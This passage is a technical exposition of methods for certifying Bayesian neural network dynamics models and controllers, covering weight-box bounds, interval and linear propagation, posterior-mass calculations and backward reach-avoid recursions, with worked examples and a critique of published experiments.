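Computing $H$ exactly is intractable. Even for one fixed network, deciding whether it sends all of $Q$ into $Y$ is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Wicker and colleagues therefore collect weight boxes inside $H$, which are easy to check and measure. In each box, every weight lies in its own interval.

1. Draw a weight vector $w'$ from the posterior.
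2. Widen it to a box by letting each weight $w_j$ range over $w'_j \pm \gamma s_j$, where $s_j$ is the posterior standard deviation of that weight and $\gamma$ is a number the user picks.
3. Propagate the cell and the box through the network together, to get limits that enclose the prediction for every state in the cell and every weight vector in the box.
4. Keep the box if the limits lie inside $Y$, and discard it otherwise.
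5. Repeat with new draws, then make the kept boxes disjoint and add up their posterior mass.

The total is a certified lower bound on $P_{all}$, since every kept box is a subset of $H$ and no probability mass is counted twice. The method starts from random draws, but the bound needs no confidence level because the draws only guide where the method looks for boxes. An unlucky draw makes the bound looser but still valid. By contrast, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates a probability of this kind from samples with a stated confidence.

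A discarded box may contain only good weights, because the limits can be wider than the true range of predictions. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, add an upper bound that helps to judge how much good posterior mass is discarded. They collect boxes in which every network sends some state outside $Y$, and subtract the posterior mass of these boxes from one. If the lower and upper bounds are far apart, the boxes leave much of the posterior undecided.

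### Interval and linear propagation with uncertain weights

Verifiers for ordinary networks already pass intervals through the layers, with the weights fixed. Here the weights are intervals too. A layer computes $\zeta_i = \sum_j W_{ij} z_j + b_i$ from its inputs $z_j$ and then applies an activation function. Underlines and overlines mark lower and upper limits. A product of two numbers that each lie in an interval takes its extreme values at the corners, so

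$$\underline{\zeta}_i = \underline{b}_i + \sum_j \min\left\{\underline{W}_{ij}\underline{z}_j,\; \underline{W}_{ij}\overline{z}_j,\; \overline{W}_{ij}\underline{z}_j,\; \overline{W}_{ij}\overline{z}_j\right\},$$

and the upper limit $\overline{\zeta}_i$ uses $\overline{b}_i$ and the maximum. The usual activation functions are increasing, so applying them to both limits gives the limits for the next layer. In a closed loop, one first encloses the controller's actions over the cell in the same way and then feeds the state and action intervals to the dynamics model.

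A model with two hidden units shows how this works and where it loses precision. Let the state $x$ lie between 1 and 2, and let the predicted next state be

$$y = c_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1x) + c_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t).$$

The weight box is $a_1\in[0.9,1.1]$, $a_2\in[0.4,0.6]$, $c_1\in[0.9,1.1]$ and $c_2\in[-1.1,-0.9]$. The network at its centre halves the state. The target is $[0,2]$.

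Interval propagation bounds the first unit's output to $[0.9,2.2]$ and the second's to $[0.4,1.2]$. Multiplying by the output weights gives $[0.81,2.42]$ and $[-1.32,-0.36]$, and adding these gives $y\in[-0.51,2.06]$. This interval extends past both ends of the target, so the method discards the box.

Yet every network in the box sends every $x$ in the set into the target. Both units are always active, so $y=(c_1a_1+c_2a_2)x$. The bracketed factor lies between $0.81-0.66=0.15$ and $1.21-0.36=0.85$, so $y$ lies in $[0.15,1.70]$. The lower limit of $-0.51$ came from combining the first unit's output at $x=1$ with the second unit's output at $x=2$, although both units receive the same $x$.

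Linear bound propagation avoids this error. For each unit it carries two linear functions of the state and the weights, one below the unit's value and one above it. The product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain input is not linear, but McCormick's inequalities enclose it:

$$\underline{W}z + W\underline{z} - \underline{W}\,\underline{z} \;\le\; Wz \;\le\; \overline{W}z + W\underline{z} - \overline{W}\,\underline{z}.$$

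The left-hand inequality is just $(W-\underline{W})(z-\underline{z})\ge 0$ multiplied out. Applied to both layers of the example, the inequalities give

$$y \;\ge\; 0.15\,x + 0.9\,a_1 - 1.1\,a_2 + 0.9\,c_1 + 0.4\,c_2 - 0.52.$$

The first unit contributes $0.81x$ and the second $-0.66x$, which partly cancel before any number replaces $x$. Over the cell and the box, the right-hand side has a minimum of 0.15 and the corresponding upper function has a maximum of 1.70, so the box passes.

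The linear bounds are exact here only because both units stay active. When a unit's input can have either sign, a linear upper bound has to pass above the kink in the ReLU. For inputs between $-1$ and 1, the tightest such bound is 0.5 at zero, where the ReLU is 0, and these gaps accumulate over units and layers. Linear propagation is also slower. In one test by Wicker and colleagues on a collision-warning network with 512 hidden units, it took 723 seconds, while interval propagation took 136.

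### How much of the posterior a box holds

If the posterior is Gaussian and the weights are independent, with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, the mass of a box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ is a product over all $n_w$ weights:

$$P(\text{box}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n_w} \frac12\left[\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt2\,s_j}\right) - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sqrt2\,s_j}\right)\right].$$

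Here erf is the error function, and each factor is the probability that one weight lies in its interval. The formula takes little computation, but a product of hundreds of factors below one can be tiny. The puck's network has 554 weights. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean contains a single weight with a probability of about 95 per cent, so the probability that all 554 weights lie in their intervals is $0.9545^{554}$, or about $6\times10^{-12}$.

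| Half-width of the box, in standard deviations | Mass if centred on the posterior mean | Average mass if centred on a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6\times10^{-12}$ | $7\times10^{-42}$ |
| 3 | 0.22 | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |

The last column matters because the method centres its boxes on draws from the posterior. In 554 dimensions, a draw is away from the mean in many coordinates, and each offset reduces the posterior mass inside the box. Starting with a box centred at the mean is therefore better than starting with a sampled one, unless the box at the mean fails the check.

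Adding more boxes does not make up for using narrow ones. Among boxes with a half-width of two standard deviations, the one centred at the mean holds the most posterior probability, so covering half of the posterior would take at least $8\times10^{10}$ disjoint boxes. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) show that with 1,000 weights, even a box extending three standard deviations either side of the mean holds less than 0.08 of the posterior probability, and they conclude that exponentially many boxes would be needed.

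The width a box needs to hold a given share of the posterior grows slowly with the number of weights. To hold half of it, a central box must extend about 3.2 standard deviations either side of the mean for 554 weights and about 4.5 for 100,000. One wide box can therefore easily hold enough of the posterior, but its predictions must also pass the check, which is difficult because the box includes networks that are very improbable under the posterior.

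A box of weights can allow prediction errors that are extremely unlikely. Suppose only the 50 weights into one output are uncertain, each with standard deviation $s$, and all 50 hidden units have the value $h$. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the prediction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}\,sh$, or about $7sh$. But a box that extends 4 standard deviations either side of each weight's mean includes the network in which all 50 weights are too large by $4s$, and that network's prediction is off by $200sh$. This is 28 standard deviations of the prediction, whereas 2.2 would cover 97 per cent of the predictions. If the puck's predicted next position had a standard deviation of 0.01, the box would allow errors of 0.28 in either direction, which is more than the 0.175 that the puck travels in a step at a speed of 0.5.

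Better propagation cannot remove this looseness, because the box does contain the extreme networks. The only options are to enlarge the target, collect more data to narrow the posterior, or shrink the box, which then contains less posterior mass.

### Adding up the boxes

Kept boxes often overlap, and counting their shared mass twice would make the bound unsound. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the product formula gives its mass too. Subtracting the masses of all pairwise overlaps from the sum of the boxes' masses gives a lower bound on the mass of their union. Wicker and colleagues use this Bonferroni bound in their robustness paper.

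Batten and colleagues found that the released code for the 2020 method did this addition incorrectly. It merged the intervals from all kept boxes separately for each weight, then multiplied the resulting probabilities. With two weights and the kept boxes $[0,1]\times[0,1]$ and $[1,2]\times[1,2]$, it counts the whole square $[0,2]\times[0,2]$, half of which nobody has checked. With 554 weights, two boxes arranged this way would fill only 2 of the $2^{554}$ equal parts of the region counted. Batten and colleagues conclude that the published probabilities were large overestimates, although the method itself is correct. Those probabilities include the values between 0.97 and 0.9999 for the collision warnings, which are therefore unreliable.

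Some results in the robustness paper are also hard to reconcile with the formula. For networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, Wicker and colleagues report that $P_{all}$ exceeds 0.98 on 74 per cent of 1.8 million input regions. They used five boxes per region, each with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations, and they report that the networks have about 5,000 parameters. With that many parameters, five such boxes hold less than $10^{-26}$ of the probability mass of a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, so the stated settings cannot have produced a bound of 0.98. Engineers who use such a tool can check for this kind of error by calculating the mass of the central box by hand and multiplying it by the number of boxes, since no correct total exceeds that product.

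### When the posterior is a list of samples

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo returns a list of weight vectors instead of a Gaussian. A single weight vector has probability zero under a continuous posterior, but one can replace the posterior with the list and give each vector equal probability, which is 0.002 for the puck's 500 samples. Each box of weights then shrinks to a point, so each check covers one ordinary network with fixed weights. The bound is the fraction of samples that pass.

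Using weight samples removes most of the trouble with dimension, because there is no box to widen, no product of 554 factors, and no overlap between distinct points. In the tests on turn advisories, Wicker and colleagues needed 0.073 seconds per bound with samples, against 0.544 with a Gaussian posterior. Propagation may still reject a network that sends the whole cell into the target, but a verifier that decides every case for fixed weights would give the exact fraction of the 500 sampled networks that do so.

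The certificate would not be exact for the posterior that the samples approximate. Suppose a set of weights with posterior probability 0.001 would drive the puck into the obstacle. With 500 independent draws, the chance that none falls in this set is 0.61, and the certificate would then give the set zero probability. Correlation between successive draws usually raises the chance of missing it. Turning the sample fraction into a statement about the posterior requires a confidence bound, so the result is no longer certain.

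Gaussian posteriors with correlated weights, which SWAG can produce, give the boxes positive mass, but the product formula no longer applies. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the mass by Monte Carlo sampling. The total is then a sound bound only if one can also bound the sampling error.

### Letting the boxes grow

Wicker and colleagues use the same $\gamma$ for every box, so a user has to guess a width that is large enough to hold probability mass and small enough to pass verification. Batten and colleagues' first algorithm avoids this guess by starting with a small box around each draw, widening it in equal increments while linear propagation still confirms it, and keeping the last box that passed. With the same draws and starting width, the resulting bound is at least as high as with fixed boxes.

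Their second algorithm also uses the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. If raising a weight moves the prediction away from the edge of the target, the box can extend further up than down in that weight. Weights that feed into an inactive unit have no local effect, so the box can extend further in both directions. On one image, using the gradient raised the certified probability from 0.365 to 0.978. It doesn't always help, because a box that stretches too fast may fail its first check.

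Batten and colleagues corrected the code error and gave all methods the same number of propagations. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the average certified probability for a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was 26.0 per cent with fixed boxes, 56.9 per cent with uniform growth and 58.4 per cent with the gradient. With 512 units, the figures were 10.0, 35.0 and 37.3 per cent. With two layers of 1,024 units, all three methods returned zero.

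Some methods work on these networks, even though the smallest has about 100,000 weights, because the posteriors are extremely narrow, with standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$. A box of 4.5 standard deviations then changes each weight by less than 0.00005, so the networks inside it are nearly identical. Batten and colleagues therefore also trained two networks with standard deviations of about $10^{-3}$, for which the gradient method reached 71.8 and 56.4 per cent. A dynamics model trained on a few hundred trajectories may well have a much wider posterior than these, so the percentages don't indicate how well the method would work on it.

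### Averaging over the weights instead of boxing them

Berrada and colleagues avoid weight boxes by bounding an average over the posterior separately for each input. Write $z_0=x$ for the input, $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the outputs of successive layers, and $c(z_K)$ for a cost, for instance 1 if the prediction misses the target and 0 otherwise. The weights of different layers must be independent. For any functions $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$, the expected cost at every input in $Q$ is at most

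$$\max_{x\in Q}\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(z_1)\mid x] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{z_k}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_{k+1}(z_{k+1})\mid z_k]-\lambda_k(z_k)\Big) + \max_{z_K}\Big(c(z_K)-\lambda_K(z_K)\Big).$$

If we replace the maxima with expectations, the $\lambda$ terms cancel in pairs and only the expected cost remains. Maxima are at least as large as expectations, so the original total is an upper bound on the expected cost. The advantage of this bound is that each maximum involves a single layer, and an optimiser can adjust the functions $\lambda_k$ to make the bound as low as possible. The best choice makes the bound exact, but finding it is intractable, so Berrada and colleagues mostly use linear functions.

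On an MNIST network with one layer of 512 units, they certified 74.6 per cent of the images, compared with 60.2 per cent using linear propagation alone. Propagation took 16 seconds, and the optimisation added about 520 more. These results are not comparable with those of Batten and colleagues, who report a probability averaged over images rather than the percentage of images certified.

The maxima are useful only if each layer's output is bounded, which a Gaussian posterior does not guarantee. Berrada and colleagues therefore cut the posterior off at three standard deviations for each weight. For the puck's network, this would keep a posterior mass of 0.22, so an event that is certain under the truncated posterior has a guaranteed probability of only 0.22 under the full one. Larger networks lose much more of the posterior. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) calculate in *BNN-DP* that the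 same cut-off keeps 0.1 per cent of it for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units.

BNN-DP handles the full Gaussian. It treats the layers of the network like the time steps of a random process and works backwards from the output. Let $h$ be the function of the output whose average is wanted. The recursion defines $V_K(z)$ as the expected value of $h$ when $z$ enters the last layer, and each earlier function as

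$$V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_k(z_k)\mid z_{k-1}=z\right],$$

so that $V_0(x)$ is the average wanted for input $x$. These functions match the ideal choice of $\lambda_k$ in the method of Berrada and colleagues. Adams and colleagues enclose each one between piecewise linear functions, which they can compute because, for a fixed $z$, the weighted sum entering a hidden unit is exactly Gaussian. If it has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected output of a ReLU unit is $m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard Gaussian. For $m=0$ and $s=1$ this is 0.40, although a unit that received exactly the mean would output 0.

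Independent errors now cancel, and the factor of 28 from the weight box does not arise. One of the test sets, Kin8nm, describes the motion of an eight-link robot arm, so it is closer to a dynamics model than images are. With one hidden layer of 256 units, BNN-DP bounded the average prediction over a small input box to a range of width 0.040. The method of Berrada and colleagues gave a width of 24.7, even with the posterior cut off at three standard deviations. With two such layers, the widths were 0.97 for BNN-DP and about 2,700 for the other method. With three, BNN-DP gave a width of 69, too wide to be useful.

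However, a reach-avoid certificate cannot use the bounds on Kin8nm directly, because they bound an average prediction rather than the probability of landing in the target. Like the centre of the Gaussian in moment matching, the average can lie where no network sends the puck, for instance inside the target when every individual prediction is outside it. The certificate would need $h$ to be the probability of landing in $Y$ once the noise $v_k$ is added to the prediction. This looks feasible, since Adams and colleagues note that the method extends to any $h$ for which one can compute linear bounds, but their experiments cover only average predictions and classification.

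### Verifiers for random inputs

Much recent work called probabilistic verification makes the inputs random and keeps the weights fixed. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) bounds the probability that a fixed network's output satisfies a linear constraint when its input follows a known distribution. It splits the problem on the sign of the input to a single ReLU unit. The unit is linear in each half, so linear propagation becomes tighter. The algorithm adds up the parts' probability bounds and next splits the part whose bounds are furthest apart. Wang and Tsiotras prove that, for ReLU networks, it never certifies a false claim and certifies every true one.

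In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into boxes instead. They sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, fit a regression tree to them, and use its leaves as boxes. They then use linear propagation to label each box safe, unsafe or undecided, and repeatedly split the undecided box with the most probability mass. They report speed-ups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound.

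The probability mass of each box is the same product of erf terms as before, but with one factor per input instead of one per weight. For a six-dimensional Gaussian, a central box with a half-width of 4 standard deviations contains 0.9996 of the mass, and splitting it into smaller boxes is computationally feasible. With a sampled posterior, one could run such a verifier on each of the 500 networks, for example to account for a noisy measurement of the puck's state.

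These tools cannot easily be reused by treating the 554 weights as extra inputs. A ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear in its input, and the completeness proof of Wang and Tsiotras depends on this. Once the weights of successive layers vary too, the output contains products of weights. Batten and colleagues say these products are why exact methods for ordinary networks, which encode the network as a mixed-integer linear programme, do not carry over directly to BNNs.

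## Working backwards from the goal over a partition of the state space

A backward recursion combines the one-step bounds from the previous section into a certificate for the whole horizon. It starts at the last time step, where the puck's position determines whether it has succeeded, and computes the probability of success one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. Wicker and colleagues published this method for BNN dynamics models in 2021, and their later paper adds algorithms for choosing the controller.

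### The exact recursion

Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that a puck in state $x$ at step $k$ enters the goal by step $N$ and is safe until it does. Write $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ for the function that is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ for the same function of the safe set. Then

$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1})\,\big|\,x_k=x\big].$$

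If the puck is in the goal, the task has already succeeded, so the value is 1 at every step. If the puck is outside both the goal and the safe set, the task has failed and both terms are zero. From a safe state, the probability of success is the expected value $\mathbb{E}$ of $V_{k+1}$ at the next state, where the next state follows the posterior predictive distribution for the action $\pi_k(x)$.

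Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that $V_k(x)$ equals the reach-avoid probability over the remaining steps (their Proposition 1). At step $N$ the two agree by definition. If they agree at step $k+1$, the probability of success from the next state $\bar{x}$ is $V_{k+1}(\bar{x})$, regardless of how the system got there, and averaging over $\bar{x}$ gives $V_k(x)$. This argument needs the Markov property, so $V_0$ is the per-step probability $P_{step}$.

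It is impossible to compute $V_k$ exactly for the puck, because the predictive distribution has no closed form and $V_k$ has a separate value at every point of a four-dimensional space.

### One number per cell

The method divides $S\cup G$ into finitely many cells and stores one number $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$, chosen so that $K_k(q)\le V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell. At the last step, $K_N(q)$ is 1 if the whole cell lies in the goal and 0 otherwise. Every state outside the partition counts as unsafe and has the value 0.

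The noise $v_k$ needs separate treatment because a Gaussian is unbounded. Wicker and colleagues pick a probability $\eta$, 0.99 in their experiments, and set $\epsilon=\sqrt{2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(\eta)$ so that each noise component lies within $\pm\epsilon$ with probability $\eta$. For $\eta=0.99$, $\epsilon$ is about $2.6\sigma$. All $n$ components lie within these limits with probability $\eta^n$, and the method treats any noise outside them as a failure.

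Next, they cut the range of probabilities at thresholds $0=v_0\le v_1\le\dots\le v_{n_p}=1$. (These $v_i$ have nothing to do with the noise $v_k$.) For each interval between neighbouring thresholds there is a projecting weight set,

$$H_i = \{\,w : v_{i-1}\le K_{k+1}(q')\le v_i \text{ for every cell } q' \text{ containing some } f^w(x,\pi_k(x))+\gamma\,\},$$

where $x$ ranges over the cell $q$ and $\gamma$ over the noise box $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n$. In words, a weight vector belongs to $H_i$ if it sends the puck from anywhere in $q$, under any moderate disturbance, to cells whose certified values all lie between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$. This is the set $H$ of the previous section, with the target $Y$ replaced by the states that have certified values in a given range. For a cell in the safe set, the recursion is

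$$K_k(q) = \eta^n\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\int_{H_i} p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw,$$

and for a cell in the goal, $K_k(q)=1$. Each term multiplies the posterior mass of the weights that lead to cells of a certain quality by the lowest value that quality allows.

### Why the bound holds

Theorem 1 of Wicker and colleagues says that $K_k(q)$ is at most the lowest value of $V_k$ in the cell, provided that the sets $H_i$ do not overlap. The proof is again an induction from the last step. Suppose that $K_{k+1}$ is a valid lower bound, take any state $x$ in a safe cell $q$, and write $u=\pi_k(x)$. Averaging over the noise first and the weights second gives

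$$V_k(x) = \int\left[\int V_{k+1}(f^w(x,u)+\gamma)\,\mathcal{N}(\gamma\mid 0,\sigma^2I)\,d\gamma\right]p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

Since $V_{k+1}$ is never negative, ignoring all noise outside the box $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n$ can only lower the result. Inside the box, replace $V_{k+1}$ by its lowest value, which leaves a factor $\eta^n$:

$$V_k(x)\ \ge\ \eta^n\int \min_{\gamma\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}V_{k+1}(f^w(x,u)+\gamma)\;p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

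We then ignore all weights outside the sets $H_i$. For a weight vector in $H_i$, the puck lands in cells where $K_{k+1}$ is at least $v_{i-1}$, and $V_{k+1}$ is at least $K_{k+1}$ by the induction hypothesis. Replacing $V_{k+1}$ with $v_{i-1}$ on each $H_i$ gives the formula for $K_k(q)$. These steps don't depend on where $x$ lies in the cell, so the bound holds for the whole cell.

The condition on overlaps prevents double counting. A weight vector that leads only to cells with a value of exactly $v_i$ satisfies the definitions of both $H_i$ and $H_{i+1}$, but it must be counted only once, preferably in the higher set.

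The two-sided definition of $H_i$ has an awkward consequence. A weight vector that sends part of the cell to a value of 0.75 and part to 0.85 belongs to no set if there is a threshold at 0.8, so it adds nothing to the bound. Adding thresholds can therefore make the bound worse. Sorting each weight vector by the worst value it leads to avoids this. With

$$m(w) = \min_{x\in q,\;\gamma\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} K_{k+1}\big(\text{cell of } f^w(x,\pi_k(x))+\gamma\big),$$

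the quantity $\eta^n\int m(w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$ is a valid bound by the same proof, and no choice of thresholds gives a higher one.

### A worked example with three cells

In a simple example, the state lies on a line. The cell $[0,1)$ is the goal, the cells $[1,2)$ and $[2,3)$ are safe, and everything else is unsafe. There is no noise, so $\eta^n=1$. The dynamics model is $x'=x-w$, and the posterior puts probability 0.8 on $w=1$, 0.15 on $w=0.5$ and 0.05 on $w=1.5$. The state has to move left into the goal without overshooting it.

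With one step left, only the goal has a value above zero. From $[1,2)$, $w=1$ moves the cell exactly onto the goal. With $w=0.5$ the cell moves to $[0.5,1.5)$, whose right half misses the goal. With $w=1.5$ it moves to $[-0.5,0.5)$, whose left half is unsafe. Only $w=1$ takes the whole cell into the goal, so the bound is 0.8. From $[2,3)$, no value of $w$ does, so the bound is 0.

The calculation for two steps left uses the values for one step left, which are 1 for the goal, 0.8 for $[1,2)$ and 0 for $[2,3)$. From $[1,2)$, $w=1$ again leads to the goal and contributes $0.8\times1=0.8$. With $w=0.5$ the state lands in the goal or in $[1,2)$. The lower of their values is 0.8, so this contributes $0.15\times0.8=0.12$. With $w=1.5$ part of the cell still becomes unsafe, which contributes 0, so the total is 0.92. From $[2,3)$, $w=1$ leads to $[1,2)$ and contributes $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. With $w=1.5$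 the state lands in $[0.5,1.5)$, where the lowest value is 0.8, and this contributes $0.05\times0.8=0.04$. With $w=0.5$ part of the cell stays in $[2,3)$, which has value 0, so this contributes 0 and the total is 0.68.

This example is small enough to compute $V_k$ exactly:

| Steps left | Bound for $[1,2)$ | Lowest true value | Bound for $[2,3)$ | Lowest true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
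| 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.735 |

The loss of 0.05 with one step left occurs because the method requires the same weights to work for the whole cell. States in the left half of $[1,2)$ reach the goal with $w=0.5$ and states in the right half with $w=1.5$, so every state's probability of reaching the goal is at least 0.05 higher than the bound.

With two steps left, the loss of 0.03 for $[1,2)$ has a different cause. The states in the left half have the lowest true value, and with $w=0.5$ they all land in the goal. The method gives them only 0.8 for this because other states in the cell land outside the goal. For $[2,3)$, the states in the right half have the lowest true value. Of the 0.055 gap there, 0.04 arises because the method used 0.8 for $[1,2)$ with one step left, where the true value is at least 0.85. Errors in the cell values therefore carry over from each step to the one before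 it in time.

Halving the cells removes all of these losses, because each half-cell then moves exactly onto another half-cell or out of the partition. On a line this only doubles the number of cells, but in the puck's four dimensions halving every side produces 16 times as many.

The thresholds cause a further loss. A bound of 0.92 requires the thresholds 0, 0.8, 1 and 1, where the last interval contains only the value 1. With just two intervals, split at $v_1$, all weights in the lower interval are multiplied by zero. Setting $v_1=1$ keeps only $w=1$ and gives a bound of 0.8. Setting $v_1=0.8$ also keeps $w=0.5$ but multiplies everything by 0.8, which gives $0.95\times0.8=0.76$. The best bound from two intervals is therefore 0.8. An extra threshold can also lower the bound. Adding one at 0.9 to the four above drops $w=0.5$ from the calculation, because it leads to values on either side of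 the new threshold (0.8 and 1), and the bound falls from 0.92 to 0.8.

All of these figures are calculated with a new $w$ drawn at each step. If the same $w$ is used for both steps, states in the right half of $[2,3)$ succeed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.735, and states in the left half with 0.85 instead of 0.9375. The bound of 0.68 is below all four numbers, but Theorem 1 guarantees this only when $w$ is redrawn at each step.

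### The certification algorithm

Algorithm 1 of Wicker and colleagues combines this recursion with the weight boxes of the previous section. They present it for two probability intervals.

1. Set the value of every goal cell to 1 and of every other cell to 0.
2. Go back one time step. For each cell outside the goal, set $v_1$ to the highest value that any cell within a distance $\rho_x$ has at the following step.
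3. Draw a weight box with margin $\rho_w$ and propagate it together with the cell, as in the previous section. Adding the noise margin $\epsilon$ gives a box $\bar{X}$ that contains every next state considered.
4. Keep the weight box if every cell that $\bar{X}$ touches has a value of at least $v_1$.
5. After $n_s$ draws, multiply the total posterior mass of the kept boxes by $v_1$ and $\eta^n$, and store the product as the cell's new value.
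6. Repeat from step 2 until time 0.

The test in step 4 has no upper limit, since the upper interval ends at 1, so weights that straddle two intervals cause no problem here. The bound is valid for any $v_1$. Wicker and colleagues report that the neighbourhood rule works well in practice, but in the three-cell example the bound can depend heavily on $\rho_x$. For the cell $[2,3)$ with two steps left, if $\rho_x$ is 0.5, the best neighbour is $[1,2)$ with a value of 0.8, and the bound is the full 0.68. If $\rho_x$ is 1.5, the neighbourhood includes the goal, so $v_1$ becomes 1, no weight passes the test, and the bound is 0.

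Using two intervals also stops the bound from improving with time. With a third step, the full recursion raises the bounds for the two safe cells to 0.938 and 0.884, because a state that has not yet reached the goal can still reach it in the extra step. With two intervals and a small $\rho_x$, the bounds stay at 0.8 and 0.68 however long the horizon is. An implementation could avoid this with almost no extra computation by recording, for each weight box, the lowest value among the cells that $\bar{X}$ touches. It could then multiply each box's mass by that value and add up the products, counting any overlap between boxes only once. This would make $v_1$ unnecessary.

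On the puck's grid, the bound loses a lot of tightness because states from one cell spread over several cells in a single step. The main experiments use cells 0.02 wide in each position coordinate and 0.08 wide in each velocity coordinate. Over one time step, the spread in velocity alone adds $0.35\times0.08=0.028$ to the spread in position. Even if the weights were known exactly and there were no noise, the puck's possible positions after one step would span 0.048 in each direction and touch at least three cells. The algorithm uses the worst of these cells. Near the edge of an obstacle, one of them is often unsafe, which makes the bound for that weight box zero even if nearly every state in the original cell leads well clear of the obstacle.

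Working backwards has an advantage over enclosing the puck's trajectory forwards from the start. A forward enclosure grows at every step because each box of possible states is computed from the previous one, and after a few dozen steps it may cover most of the arena. The backward recursion starts from a small cell at every step, so its errors lower the probabilities instead of enlarging the boxes.

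Other methods bound the same recursion without cells. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, look for a continuous function of the state for each number of remaining steps. The function may exceed the limits for a valid lower bound by small amounts: $\alpha_i$ on the goal and unsafe sets with $i$ steps left, and $\beta_i$ in the recursion at that step. If $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the function over the starting states with all $N$ steps left, then

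$$P_{reach}\ \ge\ \gamma-\Big(\alpha_N+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\Big).$$

They choose polynomials for these functions and find the coefficients by convex optimisation, which avoids a grid that becomes impractical in high dimensions. Unlike a partition, which can follow the edge of the goal exactly, a polynomial cannot jump from 0 to 1 there. Their formulation also assumes polynomial dynamics, though they suggest handling other dynamics by relaxing them piece by piece. For a BNN, one would also have to bound the average of the polynomial over the posterior.

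### The 2021 experiments

In the 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues test the method in three environments. In Simple Navigation, the agent has to reach a box near the origin. Obstacle Avoidance puts an obstacle between the agent and its goal, and in Zigzag the agent has to steer around a series of triangles. The five agents are the puck, a planar car with three state variables, a hovercraft, and two robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. For the larger robot, they certify only a single time step, because a full partition would have too many cells.

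All dynamics models have one hidden layer of 64 or 128 units. Wicker and colleagues fit them with Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN), a variational inference method that gives a Gaussian posterior, so the mass of a weight box can be computed with the product of erf terms. They collect data and learn the controllers with the planning method of Chua and colleagues, which simulates many random action sequences on the model and takes the first action of the best one.

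They then compare the certified bounds with simulated success rates for starting states close to the goal:

| Environment and agent | Simulated, learned controller | Certified | Simulated, synthesised controller | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Navigation, puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Zigzag, car | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Simple Navigation, hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

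The certified figures are averages over the cells in which the simulated trajectories start, so the two columns for each controller cover the same part of the state space. They are therefore fairer to compare than the later paper's averages over the whole state space. The gap between the columns is 0.21 to 0.33 for the learned controllers. For the synthesised controllers, it is 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft and 0.15 for the car.

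The simulations run on the learned model, with $x_k$ generated by the BNN and its noise term. The comparison therefore measures how tight the bound is, but does not test whether the bound holds for the plant. If the BNN misjudged the friction, the bound and the simulated rate would both be wrong in the same way, and the table would look just as good as long as the controller did well on the learned model.

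The simulated rates are also imprecise. Wicker and colleagues report using 100 trajectories for each estimate, so the standard error of the 0.738 is about 0.04. A count out of 100 cannot produce 0.738, so it is presumably an average of several estimates. With 100 successes in 100 runs, a true rate of 0.97 is still plausible.

The bounds vary more away from the goal. In Simple Navigation, with a horizon of 30 steps, the puck's bounds are close to 1 even for some cells many steps away. In Obstacle Avoidance, the cells directly behind the obstacle have a bound of 0, although simulated trajectories from there reach the goal safely. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to the bound being conservative. In Zigzag, the obstacles are large, and they describe the bounds for a large share of the starting cells as overly conservative.

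Batten and colleagues found an error in how the released 2020 code integrates over weight boxes, and these bounds rely on the same kind of integration. If the 2021 code shares that routine, its bounds are also too high. Comparing them with the simulated success rates would not reveal the error, because an invalid bound can still lie below the success rate.

### Choosing actions to raise the bound

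Once the recursion exists, it can also choose the controller. Instead of evaluating the action that a given controller takes in each cell, one tries different actions and keeps the one with the highest bound. For a safe cell, the recursion becomes

$$K^*_k(q) = \sup_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\,R(q,k,u,i),$$

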